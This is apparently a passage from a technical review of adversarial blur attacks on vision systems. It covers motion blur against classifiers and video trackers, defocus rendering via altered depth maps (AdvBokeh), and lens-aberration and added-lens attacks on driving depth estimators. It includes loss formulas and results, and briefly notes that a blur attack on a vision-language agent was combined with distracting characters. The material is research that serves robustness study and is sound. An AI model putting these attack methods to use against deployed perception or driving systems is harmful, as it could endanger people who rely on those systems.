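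All seven noise attacks score between 39.0% and 40.0% on the first of the three networks, although their scores differ widely elsewhere. On the noise-removing network, the one-step attack FGSM reached 2.1% and TI-DIM 38.3%. Such similar scores on the first network suggest that most of the 39% are pictures it gets wrong without an attack. But if those errors also counted towards the blur scores, object-only Gaussian blur could not score as low as 13.9%. Guo and colleagues probably scored the blur and noise attacks differently, so the last column can't support a comparison between them. It is also weak evidence that noise-resistant networks are unusually vulnerable to blur.

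### Why blurred pictures fool more than one network

Guo and colleagues explain transfer by where the damage lies. For each adversarial picture and each network, they looked for the smallest region that causes the error. They did this by fading between the blurred and the sharp picture with a mask $M$, and choosing the mask that minimises

$$f_y\big(M\odot B + (1-M)\odot I\big) + \lambda_1\|M\|_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

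The first term is the network's score for the correct label. The second keeps the region small, and the third, total variation, keeps it from breaking into specks. They computed masks for four networks and measured how much the masks differed at each pixel. The masks differed less for ABBA than for FGSM and MI-FGSM, and ABBA's pictures also scored higher on a measure of transfer. They concluded that blur transfers because it damages regions that different networks all depend on.

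The masks may agree across networks simply because blur leaves flat areas unchanged. A patch of clear sky looks the same in the sharp and blurred pictures, so covering it with the mask has no effect, and the mask for any network has to cover edges and texture instead. Noise changes the sky too, so its masks have more places to differ.

The explanation also conflicts with the main results on ordinary networks. If agreement between masks produced transfer, ABBA should beat MI-FGSM there, but ABBA fooled those networks about 31% of the time and MI-FGSM about 47%. Guo and colleagues ran the noise attacks in different software for the mask experiment, which may account for the conflict.

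Another of their baselines offers a better test. This attack searches for the part of the picture where a fixed Gaussian blur does the most harm, and blurs only that part. On all four source networks it succeeds exactly as often as ordinary Gaussian blur, which suggests that it fools them on the same pictures with less blur. But when the attack is made for Inception-v3, it fools Inception-v4 on only 3.6% of the pictures, compared with 22.7% for Gaussian blur of the whole picture.

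Reducing the blur to the minimum needed to fool one network removes most of the transfer to other networks. The transfer therefore seems to come from the extra blur. Blurring the whole picture removes fine detail that many networks use, whichever network guided the search. This fits Dodge and Karam's suggestion that networks rely on texture, as well as the weak transfer of object-only ABBA. Computing the masks for random blurs of equal size would test this directly. If those masks agree as well as ABBA's do, the search contributes little to the transfer.

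### Motion blur against current models

ABBA attacked convolutional networks from roughly 2016 to 2019, which recognise pictures by sliding small filters over them. Its success rates were measured on those networks, not on the vision transformers that have replaced many of them. The method would still apply to newer models because it needs only a loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels. An attacker who wants to lower the probability that a vision-language model gives the correct answer can compute both if the model's weights are public.

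No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to search for the most harmful motion blur against a vision transformer that classifies photographs, a CLIP-type model (one that matches pictures with descriptions), a vision-language model or a single-image object detector. The closest work is the attack by Bouzidi and colleagues on transformers that track many pedestrians through a video.

These trackers keep a vector for each person and carry it from frame to frame. The attack tunes the simulated camera vibration so that the vector in the current frame differs as much as possible from the previous one, and also pushes the vector towards zero. The tracker then has trouble matching the person in this frame to the person it was following. Each blurred frame is the average of 10 shifted copies, and the attack blurs three frames at a time.

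Bouzidi and colleagues measured the damage with HOTA, a score that combines how well a tracker detects people with how consistently it identifies each one. They used two collections of street video: MOT17, with about 21 people per frame, and MOT20, with about 150.

| Tracker | MOT17, clean | MOT17, blurred | MOT20, clean | MOT20, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 36.2 |
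| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 58.4 | 69.6 | 62.3 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 49.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 52.3 | 64.3 | 57.7 |

Most of the loss comes from confused identities. For MOTR on MOT20, the identity part of the score fell from 75.9 to 39.7, while the detection part fell only from 40.6 to 34.1. In one example, MOTR still hadn't recovered the original identities 15 frames after the attack. MOTRv2 and CO-MOT held up better, and Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that these trackers' stronger detectors may filter out some of the blur. Only MOTR's results clearly support their claim that crowds make the attack more effective. Samba, for example, lost less on the denser MOT20 (7.5 points) than on MOT17 (13.9 points).

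It is uncertain how much of this is due to the search. The horizontal and vertical shifts follow one full cycle of a sine wave in step, so the result is a straight streak. Changing the phase only changes which points of the cycle the 10 copies sample. The attacker therefore controls little more than the streak's length and direction, and the worst length may often be the longest one allowed. The main results compare the tuned blur with clean video and with simulated electromagnetic interference, but not with random vibrations of the same strength. A random-blur control would take little compute and would show whether the gradient search achieves more than making the vibration as strong as possible.

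Other tests of current models use motion blur without searching for the worst case. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robot models that turn camera pictures and instructions into actions. It blurs the pictures with streaks of radius 5 to 35 pixels at random angles between −45 and 45 degrees. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) applies random camera-shake paths at one fixed intensity to pictures of robot tasks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on computer-made corruptions at low, medium and high severity, and treats adversarial attacks as a separate line of research. The motion blurs in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* count as attacks because sound could cause them, not because of any search for the worst case.

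*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a competition entry that attacked a vision-language agent with blur, though not motion blur. The entry placed a local blur according to the target, then added strings of characters meant to distract the model. In tests on a stand-in for the official system, the agent's answers scored 74.5 for agreement in meaning with blur alone and 54.4 with the characters added, where a lower score means a stronger attack. The blurred picture was almost identical to the original, with a similarity of 0.998 out of 1, so these results are little evidence of what a strong motion blur would do.

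Results for one current model may not hold for another. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, who found that sensitivity to blur depends strongly on the design of the image encoder. The 2026 paper also suggests that models that read a picture in tiles at several scales may partly compensate for blur.

Higher resolution also has the drawback of preserving longer streaks. The 28-pixel streak from the shaky phone shrinks to 2 pixels in a 299-pixel input, but only to 14 in an input 2,000 pixels across, which is enough to make small print illegible. An attacker could therefore use a good deal of blur against a high-resolution model without exceeding ordinary hand shake, which would matter especially if the question is about text or other fine detail.

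## Attacking a video tracker with motion blur

A single-object tracker starts from a box drawn around an object in the first frame of a video and outputs a new box for every later frame. SiamRPN++, a widely used tracker from 2019, keeps a crop of the object from the first frame and compares it with a search region around the object's last known position. This produces a response map, a grid of scores for how well each location matches, and the tracker places the new box where the score is highest. One error can last for many frames because it centres the next search region on the wrong place.

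Two neighbouring video frames show roughly how far and in which direction each part of the scene moved, which a single photograph cannot. *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses this estimate to build an attack. Guo also led the work on the photograph attack, and both methods average shifted copies of an image.

### From two frames to one blurred frame

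The attack first computes the optical flow $U$, which gives each pixel's displacement from the previous frame $I_{t-1}$ to the current frame $I_t$. A network called PWC-Net does this. The attack then divides each displacement into $N-1$ smaller steps:

$$U^i(p) = W^i(p)\,U(p), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} W^i(p) = 1$$

The ratio $W^i(p)$ is the fraction of pixel $p$'s total motion that happens in step $i$. Because the ratios sum to one, every pixel still ends up at the position given by the flow.

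Next, the attack synthesises $N$ instants. For instant $i$ it moves $I_{t-1}$ forward along the steps already taken, moves $I_t$ back along the steps still to come, and blends the two. It then adds up the instants with accumulation weights $A^i(p)$:

$$B(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A^i(p)\, I^i(p), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} A^i(p) = 1$$

Guo, Cheng and colleagues use 17 instants. The formula gives ordinary blur from steady motion when every ratio is 1/16 and every weight is 1/17.

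The ratios and the weights do different things. Suppose a dot of brightness 100 moves four pixels to the right on a black background, and take only five instants:

| Setting | Ratios $W$ | Weights $A$ | Resulting pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blur | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/5 each | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Uneven motion | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/5 each | 20, 0, 20, 0, 60 |
| Uneven weights | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 1/2 | 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 |

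The second row shows a dot that moves quickly and then stops, which can happen in front of a real camera. With more instants, the gaps would fill in. A camera could produce the third row only if its shutter opened twice.

The ratios and weights can both differ from pixel to pixel. Each set has a fixed sum, so its last value follows from the others, and the attacker can freely choose 15 ratios and 16 weights per pixel. This comes to about two million values in a search region 255 pixels square.

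### Pulling the tracker to the background

The attack runs the tracker on the sharp frame to get the original response map, and from it builds a target map $Y^*$ whose peak lies in the background instead of on the object. It then looks for the blur that brings the tracker's response closest to this target:

$$\min_{W,\,A}\; D\big(\phi(B),\, Y^*\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the tracker's response and $D$ measures the distance between two maps. Both sum-to-one rules apply. The slow version of the attack solves this problem separately for each frame it blurs, using ten gradient steps. Because this is slow, Guo, Cheng and colleagues use it only on every fifth frame.

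The fast version trains a network once and then blurs every frame in a single step. The network, JAMANet (joint adversarial motion and accumulation predictive network), receives the 17 instants of an ordinary blur. One branch outputs corrections to the ratios and another outputs corrections to the weights. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|A^i - A^i_{\text{norm}}\|^2$$

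The first loss is the distance to the target map, as in the slow version. The second keeps the weights close to their ordinary value $A_{\text{norm}}$ of 1/17, so that the blur looks natural. It does not penalize the ratios, and $\lambda$ is only 0.001. Guo, Cheng and colleagues trained the network for about nine hours on one graphics card, using GOT-10K, a collection of more than 10,000 videos.

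### How much accuracy the trackers lose

Guo, Cheng and colleagues had full access to the two versions of SiamRPN++ they attacked. One extracts image features with the network ResNet-50, and the other uses the lighter MobileNetV2. The test videos came from the general collections OTB100 and VOT2018, the drone footage in UAV123, and the large collection LaSOT. Success measures the overlap between predicted and true boxes, and precision measures how close their centres are. The VOT2018 test restarts a tracker after it loses its object and uses expected average overlap (EAO), which reflects both accuracy and how often the tracker fails.

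| Videos and measure | ResNet-50, clean | Optimised attack | One-step attack | MobileNetV2, clean | Optimised attack | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100, success | 66.5 | 35.3 | 38.4 | 65.8 | 28.2 | 35.7 |
| OTB100, precision | 87.8 | 46.1 | 55.3 | 86.4 | 36.8 | 49.1 |
| UAV123, success | 61.1 | 38.0 | 41.2 | 60.2 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| UAV123, precision | 80.4 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 80.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
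| LaSOT, success | 49.7 | 24.5 | 23.3 | 44.7 | 16.6 | 26.0 |
| LaSOT, precision | 49.0 | 20.3 | 22.2 | 44.6 | 14.9 | 22.1 |
| VOT2018, EAO | 0.415 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.410 | 0.026 | 0.072 |

The optimised attack does more damage in all but one of these comparisons, even though it blurs only a fifth of the frames. Guo, Cheng and colleagues think this is because it picks a particular wrong position each time, while JAMANet learns a general way of making objects hard to find. They also suggest that the lighter tracker is easier to fool. The optimised attack did more damage to the lighter tracker in every case, but the one-step attack did less damage to it than to the heavier one on LaSOT and VOT2018.

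Against the ResNet-50 tracker, the optimised attack takes 662 milliseconds per blurred frame and the one-step attack takes 43. The optimised attack slows the tracker from 70 frames per second to 6.8, and the one-step attack slows it to 17.6. Video at 30 frames per second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, so even the one-step attack couldn't quite keep up with a live feed on this hardware.

### What ordinary blur does

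Guo, Cheng and colleagues also ran the attack with parts switched off. The next table shows how many points of success the ResNet-50 tracker lost on OTB100.

| What the attacker tunes | Optimised attack | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary blur) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ratios only, with uniform weights | 15.0 | 5.5 |
| Weights only, with steady motion | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Both | 31.2 | 28.1 |

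Ordinary blur barely affects the tracker. Most of the attack's damage depends on the weights, which an ordinary shutter keeps equal. With equal weights, the optimised attack retains about half of its effect and the one-step attack a fifth. JAMANet's design may explain some of this gap. It passes its ratio corrections through a tanh function, which limits them to between −1 and 1, and then through a softmax, so no single step can cover more than about a third of a pixel's total movement. The optimised attack has no such limit.

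The figure of 1.2 points is a low estimate of the harm ordinary blur can do. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) added synthetic motion blur at three severities to drone and other videos, without any search. SiamRPN++'s success score fell by nearly ten points, from 60.4 to 50.6. The videos differ from OTB100, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but two differences in method probably matter more. Liu and colleagues blur the first frame too, which spoils the crop that the tracker uses for the rest of the video. They also set the strength of the blur directly, while in the flow-based attack a slow scene produces only short streaks.

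Averaging frames from a fast camera gives a more realistic comparison. Guo, Feng and colleagues did this in *Effects of Blur and Deblurring to Visual Object Tracking* (2019), using 100 videos shot at 240 frames per second. They averaged 2, 4, 8 or 16 neighbouring frames, kept every eighth result to get video at 30 frames per second, and left the first frame sharp. Of the 23 trackers they tested, 17 became more accurate with 2-frame averages and 14 with 4-frame averages, but only 7 with 8 frames and 2 with 16.

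Averaging eight frames produces blur that covers the whole interval between two frames of the final video, the same interval that the flow-based attack simulates. Ordinary blur of that length already hurts most trackers, though a few still gain accuracy. ECO, one of the most accurate trackers in the test, lost accuracy at every level of blur. Like SiamRPN++, it relies on features from a deep network.

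As with the photograph attack, there is no random-blur control, so it is unclear how much of the 31-point loss comes from the search and how much from allowing such strange blurs.

### Transfer to other trackers

To test whether the attack transfers, Guo, Cheng and colleagues used the ResNet-50 tracker to make blurred videos, then ran four other trackers on them. DiMP and KYS have a different design. CSA and SPARK are noise attacks designed for trackers. The table gives the loss of precision on OTB100, in points.

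| Attack | SiamRPN++ with MobileNetV2 | DiMP-50 | DiMP-18 | KYS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA (noise) | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| SPARK (noise) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Optimised blur | 2.5 | 6.6 | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| One-step blur | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 12.3 |

Blur transfers better than noise to DiMP and KYS, but the losses are far smaller than the 32 to 42 points lost by the tracker it was made for. Oddly, in the first column, the tracker most like the source loses almost nothing, while the less similar ones lose up to 12 points.

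One possible reason is that DiMP and KYS update their model of the object during the video, so blurred frames can corrupt it, whereas SiamRPN++ keeps using its sharp crop from the first frame. If so, ordinary blur might hurt DiMP and KYS nearly as much. The comparison doesn't include ordinary blur, so it can't show whether the search contributes to the transfer.

The blurred frames look more natural than the noisy ones by BRISQUE, an automatic score of image quality on which lower is better. The original videos score 20.2, the optimised blur 21.4, the one-step blur 22.9, SPARK 24.8 and CSA 33.6. Judging by eye, however, Guo, Cheng and colleagues found their one-step blur more realistic than their optimised blur, which had visible artefacts. A difference of 1.5 points on BRISQUE therefore seems to be weak evidence of whether a blur could be real.

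### What is still physical

The blur follows the direction of motion in the scene, which is an improvement on inventing a movement for a photograph. Its length is also limited, because no pixel travels further than it did between the two frames. Where nothing moves, all 17 instants are the same, so the attack can't change the picture. The main assumption about exposure is that the shutter stays open for the whole interval between frames, which is 1/30 of a second at 30 frames per second. That is plausible indoors or at dusk but long for a sunny street.

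The per-pixel ratios are harder to justify. Two neighbouring pixels on a car door have almost the same flow, yet one may move the full distance in the first step and the other in the last, so the door would be torn apart halfway through the exposure. When a real car brakes, all of its pixels have nearly the same ratios.

The per-pixel weights go further, since they effectively give each pixel its own shutter. An attacker can also put all the weight on the first instant, which delays the picture by one frame instead of blurring it.

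JAMANet may break two more rules. To make the weights at each pixel sum to one, Guo, Cheng and colleagues set the weight with the lowest correction to one minus the sum of the others. This can make it negative, which no exposure can produce. For example, with three instants and corrections of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the weights become 0.63, 0.53 and −0.17. The network also outputs three values per instant at each pixel. If these are separate weights for red, green and blue, the attack can also add colour fringes.

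A version of the attack closer to real camera blur would use uniform weights and share the ratios across each object, or across the whole frame for camera shake. On OTB100, its effect would probably fall between the 1.2 points of ordinary blur and the 15.0 points of the optimised attack with uniform weights, which could mean anything from a minor problem to a serious weakness.

### Later work

Later attacks mostly moved from editing frames to disturbing the camera. *See No Evil* (2025) attacks trackers that follow objects described in words. Its methods include using sound to vibrate the camera and blur the video, as do those of the 2026 multi-object attack by Bouzidi and colleagues. *Banshee* (2026) uses sound to turn a gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies a camera. The sudden change of view makes the target seem to jump, so the tracker may switch to another object. Like the flow-based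 attack, *Banshee* exploits the tracker's dependence on the previous frame, but it does so by physically moving the camera.

As a defence, *LRR* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which Guo also co-wrote, rebuilds each incoming frame from recent ones before the tracker receives it. Under SPARK noise, this raised the precision of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 from 69.8 to 89.3. The paper tests only noise attacks and leaves motion blur to future study. Blur could well be harder to undo, because a long streak destroys much of the detail that faint noise leaves in place.

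Two other groups trained drone trackers on artificial blur. Zuo (2023), in *Adversarial Blur-Deblur Network for Robust UAV Tracking*, used a learned generator that fuses several frames into a blurred one, much as the accumulation weights do, and added a module to restore the object's appearance. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Motion Blur Robust Vision Transformers with Dynamic Early Exit*, blurred the crop of the object with straight streaks, without a search, and trained the tracker to compute similar features for the sharp and blurred crops.

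On real drone videos with motion blur, Wu and colleagues' tracker beat Zuo's by 5.5 points of precision. Wu's tracker also uses a newer kind of network, so the result doesn't show that simple blur makes better training material. Together, the blur training and a way to skip layers raised the precision of Wu's tracker by 7.0 points on the blurred videos and by 11.7 on videos in which the object changes size, so the benefit isn't specific to blur.

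Nobody appears to have published results for the flow-based attack on the newest trackers, although its code is public. Natural blur can still make these trackers lose an object. *Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX* (Aktas, Markham and colleagues, 2025) tested four trackers on 46 videos of fast-moving objects. All four are built on Segment Anything Model 2, a general model for outlining objects in video. In a clip of a falling rubber, all four lost the object on one strongly blurred frame. Three found it again on the next frame, but EfficientTAM, the lightest, missed it on three more frames.

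Such quick recovery could weaken an attack that blurs only every fifth frame. But these trackers also store recent frames in memory, so a run of blurred frames might harm them for longer than it harms a tracker that relies on one sharp crop.

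## Attacking a classifier with defocus blur

Motion blur needs movement, but a badly focused lens also blurs a still scene, by an amount that depends on each object's distance. Huang and colleagues use this dependence in an attack called AdvBokeh, first posted in 2021 and revised in 2023. It renders defocus blur onto a sharp photograph and changes the distances used in the rendering. The name comes from "bokeh", the photographers' word for the look of out-of-focus areas.

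### Rendering defocus from a depth map

A depth map gives the distance of every pixel in a picture. The physical model that Huang and colleagues start from assumes that the camera focuses on the foreground $I_f$, which therefore stays sharp. It sorts the background pixels by depth into $N$ layers. Layer $I_i$ has a mask $M_i$, which equals 1 on the layer's own pixels and 0 elsewhere, and a blur kernel $H_i$, whose size comes from the thin-lens formula for the circle of confusion. The model blurs each layer and blends the results, with the blurred masks as weights:

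$$\hat I = I_f + \sum_{i=1}^{N} (M_i * H_i)\odot(I_i * H_i)$$

As printed, the formula darkens the borders between layers. Suppose a grey wall of brightness 100 is split between two layers with almost the same blur. On the border, each blurred mask is 1/2 and each blurred layer is 50, so the formula gives 1/2 × 50 + 1/2 × 50 = 50 instead of 100.

A scene can have several hundred layers, and strongly blurred ones need large kernels. To save time, Huang and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a neural network, CoCNet (circle-of-confusion predictive network). Its inputs are the sharp picture and a depth map scaled to run from 0 to 1. CoCNet makes five filtered versions of the picture, called templates. For each one it shrinks the picture, filters every pixel with its own 11 × 11 kernel, and enlarges the result. At 1/32 of full size, a kernel 11 pixels wide covers 352 pixels of the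 original, so small kernels can imitate large blurs. The network then adds the templates $T_j$ to the sharp picture, with a separate weight $w_j$ at each pixel:

$$\hat I = I + \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\odot T_j$$

Huang and colleagues trained CoCNet on pairs of photographs taken with a Canon 7D, one at f/16, where nearly everything is sharp, and one at f/1.8. A different network estimated the depth maps. On test pairs, adding the depth map barely improved the rendering, raising its similarity to the real f/1.8 photograph, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), from 24.78 to 24.81 decibels. CoCNet evidently predicts most of the blur from the sharp picture alone, and they kept the depth input partly because the attack requires it.

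### Changing the depth map

The attack leaves the sharp picture $I$ and the rendering network $G$ fixed. It looks for the change $\delta$ to the depth map $D$ that most raises the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(f(G(I,\, D+\delta)),\, y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

The search uses ordinary gradient ascent and backpropagates through both the classifier and CoCNet. It runs for 50 rounds, and the attacker can set each pixel's depth separately.

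Huang and colleagues tried three variants of the attack. The plain one may change each depth value by up to 0.0003. The second smooths the change over neighbouring pixels, with a limit of 0.008. The third changes only the background, identified by applying a threshold to the depth map, with a limit of 0.0006. It can still alter the foreground of the finished picture, because CoCNet computes each kernel from a wide area of the depth map.

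The test used 1,000 pictures from the same 2017 competition as the ABBA experiments. The table gives the accuracy of four convolutional networks.

| Network | Sharp | Ordinary rendered defocus | Plain attack | Smoothed attack | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| VGG | 89.0% | 80.7% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| DenseNet | 94.6% | 88.5% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
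| MobileNetV2 | 88.5% | 79.7% | 2.4% | 3.8% | 2.0% |

Ordinary defocus lowers accuracy by 6 to 9 points. This is a mild effect compared with the plain disk blur in the ABBA tests, which covered the whole picture and fooled Inception-v3 30% of the time. The effect is probably milder here because CoCNet keeps the main subject sharp. The attack removes nearly all the remaining accuracy. The small differences between the three variants mean little, since each had its own limit.

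The attack transfers poorly. When Huang and colleagues tested the pictures on the three networks that had not guided the search, accuracy stayed between 64.8% and 83.2%. This was 5 to 18 points lower than with ordinary defocus, compared with 76 to 85 points lower for the network under attack. In all twelve pairs of networks, the background variant transferred best and the smoothed variant worst, but the background variant also had twice the limit of the plain attack.

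Most of the damage therefore depends on the details of one network. If the search had just found a stronger defocus, it would have removed texture that all four networks use, and would probably have done more damage to the other three. But poor transfer doesn't prove that the attack is noise, since some noise attacks transfer fairly well.

### Would a lens produce the same picture?

A photographer can change the focus distance and the aperture but not the depths in the scene, so every point on a wall facing the camera gets the same blur. AdvBokeh can assign different depths to neighbouring points on that wall, producing blur that a photographer could not get by adjusting the focus.

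The depth changes are also tiny. With the 50 mm lens from the first section at f/1.8, focused at 2 m, an object at 4 m has a blur radius of about 1.5 pixels in a picture 299 pixels wide. If the depth map's range of 0 to 1 stands for distances from 1 to 10 m, the thin-lens formula gives the following changes. The last column is for an extreme case, in which a pixel's blur disk covers only black and everything just outside it is white.

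| Variant | Limit | Change in distance | Change in blur radius | Largest change in brightness (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0003 | 2.7 mm | 0.001 pixels | 0.3 |
| Background only | 0.0006 | 5.4 mm | 0.002 pixels | 0.7 |
| Smoothed | 0.008 | 72 mm | 0.027 pixels | 9 |

The depth changes made by the plain and background-only attacks would barely alter the picture a lens produces, and saving it in the usual 8-bit format would round away most of the difference. But CoCNet turned the same depth changes into pictures that ResNet50 misclassified more than 95% of the time.

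The most likely explanation is that CoCNet carries noise from the depth map into the picture. CoCNet is a neural network that barely needs the depth map for rendering, so faint noise in the map may distort its output much as faint noise in an image changes a classifier's output. The published formulas don't force CoCNet to leave a flat patch of sky unchanged, as a real blur would. Huang and colleagues describe the method as turning noise in the depth map into an inconspicuous defocus effect, which they regard as an advantage because the result looks natural.

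It is unclear which pictures Huang and colleagues compared to get their similarity scores, so the scores don't show how much the attack changes the picture. The plain attack on ResNet50 has a PSNR of 26.56 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of 12 brightness levels. In the text, they say they compared the attacked picture with one that has ordinary defocus. If so, the typical change is about 35 times the largest change in the first row above. In a caption, they say they compared it with the sharp picture, in which case the 12 levels include the ordinary blur.

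A direct test of the explanation would be to render the original and attacked depth maps with an exact lens model, using the same aperture and focus distance, and run the classifier on both images. If accuracy on the attacked version stays near 5%, the attack has found a real weakness to defocus. If accuracy returns to about the level for ordinary defocus, the harm came from CoCNet. Based on the figures in the table, accuracy should recover for the plain and background-only attacks. For the smoothed attack, it could recover or stay low. A depth change of 0.008 is enough to matter where contrast is strong, but smoothing may have shrunk the actual changes far below that limit, since positive and negative changes cancel when averaged.

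The layer formula as printed would spoil this test. A noisy depth map breaks a wall into specks that belong to different layers, and the formula would darken the border of each speck. Adding up the blurred layers and dividing by the sum of the blurred masks avoids the problem:

$$\hat I = \frac{\sum_i I_i * H_i}{\sum_i M_i * H_i}$$

With this version, an evenly grey wall stays evenly grey whatever the depth map contains. It is still inexact at the edges of objects, where a blurred background can spill over a sharp foreground. *BokehDiff* (2025) adds that a single photograph lacks the surfaces hidden behind objects, and that cutting the scene into planes causes errors where depth jumps. *AnyBokeh* (2026) notes that physically based simulation is more realistic but needs the complete 3D geometry. The cleanest test would therefore use computer-made scenes. For ordinary photographs, comparing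 two renderings from the same program would cancel much of the error at the edges.

Even if the attacked depth maps are harmless, others could still be harmful, because the search tuned these for CoCNet. A full test would repeat the search through the lens model itself, which requires a renderer that can pass gradients back to the depth values. *AnyBokeh* cites one that also handles occlusion. The test should also require each surface to be smooth, or the search would still include walls with a different depth at every pixel.

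### Searching the settings of a real lens

An attack that a photographer could carry out would search only over focus distance and aperture. Twenty focus distances at eight apertures make 160 pictures, few enough to test them all without gradients. These include a common mistake that AdvBokeh leaves out, focusing on the background and blurring the subject. *Variable Aperture Bokeh Rendering via Customized Focal Plane Guidance* (2024) presents a rendering network that lets the user choose the focal plane and the aperture. An attacker who could change only those two settings would have no per-pixel input through which to add noise. No published attack, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to search over focus distance and aperture alone.

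The closest work searches over the faults of a lens. Optical engineers describe these faults by how far the light wave that leaves the lens departs from its ideal shape. They write this error $W$ as a sum of standard patterns, the Zernike polynomials $Z_i$:

$$W = \lambda\sum_i A_i Z_i$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $A_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$. One pattern is defocus. Others are astigmatism, which smears a point more in one direction than another, and coma, which gives it a tail like a comet's. A Fourier transform of the light wave then gives the point spread function.

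*Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, introduces an attack that uses gradient descent on these strengths to find the worst lens blur for a classifier. In *Parameterized Adverse Lens Corruptions to Probe Model Robustness to Optical Tolerances*, Bäuerle, Müller and colleagues (2026) apply such corruptions to a lens maker's accepted deviations from a design.

A search of this kind adjusts only a few numbers for a whole kernel, so it can't set each pixel separately. But it uses one kernel for the whole picture, so it can't blur near and far objects differently. The worst combination of lens faults may also not match any lens that anyone makes.

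In *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) measured the effect of lens faults without a search. They blurred ImageNet pictures with astigmatism, coma, trefoil (a three-pointed blur), and a mixture of defocus and spherical aberration, at five severities matched to the defocus in ImageNet-C. The average accuracy of 13 models fell from 76.6% to 42.7%. ResNet50 fell from 76.9% to 41.0%, and the large vision transformer ViT-L from 76.0% to 48.8%.

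These blurs are severe because the test is designed to find the limits of recognition. A model's rank under ordinary disk defocus only weakly predicted its rank under the other faults, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order. Searching over defocus alone could therefore miss a model's worst lens blur. Müller and colleagues also calculated blur kernels for 100 real lens designs at five distances from the centre of the picture. An attacker limited to those kernels would have a small set to search and would use only blurs from real designs.

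*Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) models the optical faults of a windshield in front of a car's camera with second-order Zernike terms, which cover defocus and astigmatism. It measures the algorithms' sensitivity to these faults but does not search for the worst case.

Changing only the aperture may do little to help an attacker against such cameras. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) found no statistically significant difference in detection between aperture shapes, and smaller apertures did not make detection worse. Lenses with a short focal length also produce little defocus. For example, a 6 mm lens at f/2.4, focused at 10 m, spreads a point at 3 m into a disk about 3.5 micrometres across, roughly the width of one pixel on many sensors.

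Two attacks alter the light inside the camera in ways that a focus error cannot. Kim, Kim and Song (2021), in *Light Lies*, placed a device in the optics that delays parts of the light wave by different amounts, and used gradients to choose the delays. They demonstrated the attack on real hardware and found that its patterns and its effects on the classifier differed from those of defocus, astigmatism and spherical aberration. Boloor (2021), in *Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations*, simulated a patterned aperture hidden in the lens that strengthens an adversarial patch, a printed image placed in the scene.

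### Added lenses and magnification

An extra lens in front of a camera can change the size of objects as well as their sharpness. *Adversarial Zoom Lens* (2022) fools classifiers by enlarging the picture, without blur. Its examples include jellyfish that classifiers fail to recognise, though people still can. Distortion, which bends the picture's geometry, is also separate from blur, so Müller and colleagues exclude it from their blur tests.

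The best-known added-lens attack is LensAttack, from *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024). It targets models that estimate distance from a single picture. These models usually give a shorter distance for an object that looks larger, so a lens that enlarges a car reduces its estimated distance, and a lens that shrinks the car has the opposite effect. In a simulation without blur, tripling the size of a car reduced its estimated distance from 24.7 m to 11.4 m.

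Defocus is mostly a nuisance in this attack. A concave lens with a focal length of 20 cm, held against the camera, forms an image of every distant object about 20 cm away. For a camera with a 23 mm lens at f/8, focused far away, the thin-lens formula gives a blur radius of 0.17 mm, close to the 0.18 mm for the 4 m object in the first section. A phone can refocus, but if the concave lens covers only part of the view, refocusing blurs the rest of the picture.

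Zhou and colleagues tested such lenses on a phone and on a camera mounted on a car. With the 20 cm lens placed 12 cm in front of the camera, a vehicle at 12 m should have appeared to be at 17.6 m. On the phone, the estimated distance rose from 12.7 m without the lens to 16.7 m with it, but on the car's camera it rose only from 11.7 m to 12.3 m. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger errors with strong lenses mainly to blur.

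They report an average error of 11.5% for concave lenses, relative to the distance the attacker intended. This is limited evidence of precise control, because the average includes weak settings that should hardly change the apparent distance. For example, a 50 cm lens placed 2 cm from the camera should make a vehicle at 12 m appear to be at 11.9 m.

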